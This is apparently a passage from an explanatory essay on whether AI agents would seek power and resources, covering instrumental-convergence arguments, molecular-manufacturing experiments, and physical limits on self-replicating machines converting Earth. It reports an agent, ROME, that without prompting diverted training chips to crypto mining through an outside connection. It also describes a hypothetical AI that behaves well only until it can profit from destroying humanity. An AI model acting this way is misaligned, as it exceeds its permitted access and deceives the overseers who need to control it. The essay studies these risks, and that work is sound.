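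Bostrom replies to the argument from falling returns that gaining more resources would also take less effort. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching a single successful one could eventually bring it the resources of many galaxies. Even an agent that cared only about a small region around its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways to use the resources in that region. Each addition might be worth very little, but would still be worth having if it took little enough effort to get.

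This answer works well for an agent with mature technology and no rivals. Bostrom accepts that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get or convert them, or that has competitors with similar powers. An agent that neither cares about people nor fears their response would not count harm to them as a reason to stop, so even a tiny benefit could be enough for it to go ahead.

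### How far would an agent go?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument for catastrophe often runs together. For computation, they are:

- More computation would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably try to get more computation.
- They will probably try to get so much that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

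Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow says being a billionaire would help him, but he thinks trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth. Similarly, an AI could value computation highly and still not take a planet to get it.

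Thorstad argues that the claim about catastrophe requires an AI's goals to be more than slightly wrong. An AI that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have a flawed goal but wouldn't threaten humanity. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it could outweigh that loss.

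He doubts that training will produce such extreme goals in systems that understand human morality. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This suggests that the model can identify the right answer, but it is only weak evidence about how an agent would behave after long training to achieve results.

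Thorstad also criticises the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replaced an AI's shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which the AI could never leave and where it could only count sheep. The network would offer more options than the outside world, so the theorems would imply that most reward assignments favour entering it. If real agents would enter it, designers have an easy safeguard. If a sensible agent would instead consider the sheep-counting states much the same, the number of states is also weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

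This objection works well against predictions based on counting options, but less well against arguments about a specific goal. An AI that wanted only to compute as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to acquire computers, however anyone counted its options.

Tarsney wrote his paper partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He agrees that instrumental convergence may be a poor guide to behaviour in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and seeking power is risky. He expects it to be a better guide for an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious drawbacks.

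He adds that precise probabilities may not matter much for policy, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". Gallow's distinction between a bias and a high probability is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though his results don't support a probability of catastrophe anywhere near 50%. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them with human values will be hard.

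Bostrom's strongest reply is that some agents behave well only because it helps them. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as they maintain its computers. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, though its goal would be the same. Good behaviour by a weak agent is therefore limited evidence about what it would do with much more power. Thorstad's bank example avoids this problem because his reasons for not robbing banks don't depend on the risk of getting caught.

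### A case of diverted chips

Around the end of 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent called ROME had misused computing resources during training. After the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the researchers found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted some of the project's graphics chips to mining cryptocurrency. They hadn't prompted it to do either, and they attributed the behaviour to training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks with software tools.

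The case shows that an agent can use computers for an unauthorised purpose without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that agents seek computation to help them think. ROME used chips it could already access, and mining turns computation into money, which could buy more computers but doesn't improve an agent's plans. The incident also doesn't establish that the agent had a lasting goal that the money would have served.

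## Could molecular manufacturing turn matter into computers quickly?

An agent that wants more computation also needs a way to turn rock into processors, and the conversion is worth less the longer it takes. The fastest method anyone has proposed is molecular manufacturing, in which machines, possibly ones that copy themselves, build products by guiding molecules into place. Its best-known advocate is Eric Drexler, who also designed the sugar-cube-sized mechanical computer.

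Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. Drexler proposed that a machine should instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen place on a workpiece and press it there until it bonds, a process called mechanosynthesis. In his design for a desktop "nanofactory", conveyors take simple molecules to tiny positioning devices, which join them into small parts. Larger devices combine those parts into bigger ones until the product is large enough to see. He expects such a factory to be extremely productive because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

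GiveWell's 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the performance Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations per second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and a production system could double its own equipment in the same time. The doubling matters most for converting a planet, because a factory that can make all its own parts can build another factory.

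Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described free-roaming "assemblers" that might copy themselves outdoors. He considers his analysis of these assemblers less certain than his analysis of factories, and he told GiveWell that the factories couldn't make every possible object.

### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need to control every atom near the site, and there isn't room for that many manipulators (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the atoms would bond to the manipulators and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

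Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, in an exchange of letters that appears in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes also do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

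Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy, and living things don't make crystals of silicon, steel or aluminium. If the machine doesn't use water, it needs chemistry that nobody has developed. Drexler replied that his factories contain no enzymes. Holding two molecules in the right position lets them collide repeatedly at the best angle and keeps them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the position, the molecules or the groups of atoms around them.

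Smalley wasn't persuaded. He agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He believed the list of reactions that would work reliably was bound to be very short.

Two days after the letters appeared, a new US law ordered a study of whether manufacturing from molecules upwards was feasible. The National Research Council committee that carried it out took neither side in its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but had few experiments to check them against. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with studies of space elevators. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of molecular factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could test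 the theory.

### What laboratories can do

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose researchers include Robert Freitas. The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. Researchers seldom know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so its chemistry is unpredictable. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues solved this by making the probe flat and standing tall molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure and can also react with the probe.

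To remove a single hydrogen atom from the probe, they proceeded as follows.

1. Apply a voltage to strip an iodine atom from the top of a molecule, which exposes a highly reactive pair of carbon atoms.
2. Line up the molecule with the chosen hydrogen atom.
3. Set the voltage to zero and bring the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper with each attempt.
4. Pull them apart. The hydrogen stays with the carbon because carbon binds it more strongly than silicon does.

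The same kind of molecule can leave its carbon pair behind or pull out a silicon atom. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed nine carbon pairs in an X shape and also extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed about ten silicon atoms one after another.

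| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom (Barrera and colleagues) | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared site (Cowie and colleagues) | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Extend a second carbon chain beside the first (Cowie and colleagues) | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule (Blue and colleagues) | 163 of 163 | 100% |

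These results count against Smalley's claim that such chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, because the reactions took place in a vacuum and were driven by simple mechanical motion. He was right that pushing molecules together often gives an unwanted product, as the 54% figure shows. But the researchers used the remedies Drexler had suggested. Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen except where they wanted the carbon to bond. Blue and colleagues replaced a germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs. The stronger bond to the carbon pair kept the pair attached, so the molecule pulled out silicon every time.

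But the list of reactions is still very short, and the reliability is far below what a self-copying machine would need. Freitas estimates that the simplest self-contained assembler would have about 70 million atoms. A machine that placed them two at a time without correcting mistakes would need an error rate below about one in 35 million to have a reasonable chance of success. At 93% per step, even a nine-pair pattern comes out right only about half the time. The 163 successes in a row don't rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%.

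Most of the work also took place at 4 K, although the silicon removal worked at 77 K. Chemists made the molecular tools by conventional methods, and nothing in these experiments can build a copy of itself. Each tool could perform only one transfer before the microscope had to move to another, whereas Drexler's device would perform a million operations per second.

### The case from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-copying molecular machines already exist. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe algae as solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes inside every cell join small molecules into whatever protein the cell's instructions specify, and proteins can help make other materials, such as bone. The book's story includes "neo-ribosomes",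 and researchers are already trying to make artificial ribosomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a good designer could do much better than evolution, which has to work through small changes that are each useful on their own. If an improvement requires five genes that are each present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Evolution also can't easily revise old structures. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, because the route was direct in the animals' fishlike ancestors.

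Evolution also shaped biology's materials. Proteins keep their folded shapes mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Weak forces make it easier for a random mutation to produce a slightly different protein that still works. Engineers don't need to design by random mutation, so they could use stronger materials.

Algae are proof that a machine weighing about a trillionth of a gram can copy itself using sunlight. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could turn dry rock into computers, because an alga works in water and makes only more algae, and no known organism makes diamond gears or processors. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that engineers could use soft machines like biological ones to build hard ones. Drexler prefers that route, and imagines starting with a device that works in water and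 builds objects from biological molecules. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more optimistic about scanning probes but expected them to work with only a limited range of materials. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed thought some form of the technology was possible in principle.

The speed also depends on how much experimenting the designer would need to do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run some physical tests, but they don't expect these to delay a superintelligence much. The Ottawa experiments give a small example of how hard it can be to predict a reaction without testing it. When the molecule pulls away from the silicon, either of two bonds can break. Using a simple calculation, Cowie and colleagues found that the bond holding the carbon to the silicon was slightly weaker. That suggested the carbon would stay on the molecule,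 but it usually stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the movement reproduced this result. Better simulations could therefore replace many experiments, but a machine with millions of parts would involve many reactions that nobody has tried.

### How fast copies could multiply

Suppose someone builds a self-copying machine of 10^-15 kilograms, about the mass of a bacterium. The number of doublings needed to reach Earth's mass is

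log2(6 × 10^24 / 10^-15) ≈ 132.

At one doubling a day, the 132 doublings needed to convert Earth's mass would take 132 days. Freitas estimates that the simplest assembler would take at least 100 seconds to copy itself, because it has to place 70 million atoms at about a million per second. At 100 seconds per doubling, 132 doublings would take less than four hours. Most of the conversion happens in the last few doublings. With daily doubling, the machines would still have less than a thousandth of Earth's mass after 122 days.

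This calculation assumes that every machine keeps copying itself forever. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that real machines would wear out or switch to other work. If each machine made only two copies before it failed, the number of new machines would grow by 62% per generation instead of 100%, and the same growth would take 190 generations. If each made only one, the population wouldn't grow at all.

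Sunlight, water and nutrients usually limit the exponential growth of living things. Individual cells can copy themselves in hours, and one alga doubling every day without limits would produce as much mass as all life on Earth in 102 days. But the world's living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms and, by Freitas's figures, produces new growth equal to at most about a tenth of that each year, roughly replacing what dies.

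### Materials, energy and heat

Earth is about 32% iron, 30% oxygen, 15% silicon and 14% magnesium by mass. The machines in Drexler's designs are 20% to 58% carbon, which makes up only about 0.03% of the crust. Even machines with 20% carbon would use up the crust's supply before they reached a hundred-thousandth of Earth's mass, about 17 doublings short of Earth's full mass. Sulphur is also scarce, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower in current designs. Freitas thinks that machines could in theory be made of common elements in rock, such as silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, but no laboratory has yet built anything like this.

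Energy is a tighter limit. Drexler estimated that ordinary versions of his process would use about 100 million joules per kilogram of product, roughly five times the energy released by burning a kilogram of wood. At that rate, the sunlight Earth absorbs could power the production of 1.2 billion kilograms of new machines per second, or 10^14 kilograms per day. A population of machines that doubled every day would reach this limit after about 96 days, when its mass was about one 60-billionth of Earth's. It could then add only 10^14 kilograms per day, so converting the rest of the planet would take about 160 million years.

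Drexler also suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might use only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, which would cut the time to 160,000 years. Freitas knew of no design that could use so little energy. By comparison, plants use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

Digging deeper wouldn't solve the energy problem unless the machines could use nuclear fuel on a large scale. The natural radioactivity of ordinary rock releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, hundreds of billions of times less than molecule-sized machines typically need. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would supply enough energy to process less than 3% of Earth's mass at 100 million joules per kilogram. It would also add to the heat the planet has to radiate.

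Freitas calculated how heat would affect machines that consumed living things, a scenario often called "grey goo". Living matter is a good source of both carbon and fuel, but it may not contain enough energy to convert all of it into machines. A kilogram of it contains about 230 grams of carbon, and building that much diamond-like machinery would take about 23 million joules. Burning a kilogram of wood releases only 19 million joules and uses up the carbon.

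If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds and kept Earth at 300 K, they would reach the heat limit after converting 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Limiting the warming to about 4 °C, which Freitas considered just detectable, would make the whole process take about 20 months. He assumed a cloudless sky and ignored greenhouse gases, so a real planet would warm more for the same heat. Going faster would also make the machines less accurate, because the higher temperature would make their parts shake more. One of Drexler's tiny force sensors would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 K and 16% at 1,000 K.

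Solar-powered machines in the air would limit each other's growth by blocking the light. Freitas considers dust of this kind that takes carbon from carbon dioxide. The smallest practical machine would be about half a micrometre wide, and most of it would be a shield against ultraviolet light. A single machine could multiply to cover the sky in two days if wind didn't limit its spread. Growth would then stop being exponential, and the dust would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the atmosphere. Winds of ten metres per second would take nearly a month to spread machines around the world from one release site, but only about six hours from 10,000 sites.

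He concluded that people could detect such machines early and destroy them with other molecular machines. That offers little reassurance if only the attacker has the technology.

### Converting the surface and converting the planet

Freitas estimated how fast machines could consume rock by assuming that they covered all of Earth's land and captured sunlight at 30% efficiency for eight hours a day. This would provide 6 × 10^15 watts, enough to make 6 × 10^7 kilograms of machinery per second.

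| Material converted | Mass (kilograms) | Time at Freitas's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enough Drexler cubes to use all absorbed sunlight | 4 × 10^9 | about a minute |
| Top centimetre or so of the land | 5 × 10^15 | 2.6 years |
| Top metre of the land | 4 × 10^17 | about 200 years |
| Top kilometre of the land | 4 × 10^20 | about 200,000 years |
| The whole planet | 6 × 10^24 | about 3 billion years |

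The first row leaves out the time needed to build the solar collectors. If each square metre of collector weighed one kilogram and produced 40 watts on average, it would take about a month to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Thinner collectors would take less time. A machine with this technology could therefore use most of the sunlight that reaches Earth within years, and possibly much sooner. This would leave almost all the planet's matter untouched, but people who depended on crops would die because the crops would lose their sunlight.

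Converting the rest of the planet efficiently would mean taking it apart, which requires lifting every kilogram out of Earth's gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, the total energy is

3GM²/5R,

where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth this gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules, and because the real planet is denser at the centre, the correct figure is about 2.5 × 10^32. The first kilogram takes 63 million joules to remove, but the average is only 42 million because the remaining planet keeps getting lighter. Making machines out of all this matter at 100 million joules per kilogram would take another 6 × 10^32 joules, so manufacturing would use more energy than the dismantling.

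The sunlight Earth absorbs would supply this energy far too slowly, but an agent could gradually approach capturing the Sun's whole output by launching solar collectors. At 30% efficiency, a one-kilogram collector with an area of one square metre would produce about 400 watts in space. In less than five days, it would generate as much energy as its manufacture and launch had used.

The Sun's whole output could supply the energy to dismantle Earth in about a week, but the job would take much longer because some of that energy would heat the planet. If the launching machinery wasted 5%, it would produce about 10^31 joules of heat. A planet at 300 K would need over three million years to radiate this away, and one at 3,600 K would need about 80 years. The departing matter could carry the heat instead, but it would have to leave more than 2,000 K hotter than it started. Larger radiators would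 also help, and starting with asteroids would avoid most of the problem.

### Factories that build factories

Molecular manufacturing may not be necessary for fast growth. If AI systems could run mines, factories and power stations without human labour, robots could build more robots with technology much like today's. Published estimates put the first doubling time at about a year. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of goods, net of materials. If all that output went into more factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this.

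Growth would probably speed up as robots became easier to make. In many industries, costs halve after output has doubled a few times. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests how fast robots could multiply, although robots, unlike animals, would need chip factories to reproduce.

Robot factories would start far ahead of a single microscopic machine, because the world already has a large industrial economy. Solar panels on land could supply at most about 300 times present energy use, which is about eight doublings away. Robot factories would reach that limit in about eight years if they doubled once a year, or in about five if the doubling time halved after every three doublings. A microscopic machine whose numbers doubled daily would get there in a few months, but someone would have to invent it first.

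The essential product that takes longest to make would limit how fast everything else could grow. A robot economy can't double in a year if the machines that make its chips take three years to build. The world's stock of AI chips has recently doubled in less than eight months, but only because companies spent more on chips. That growth would be hard to sustain once chips were a large share of the economy's output.
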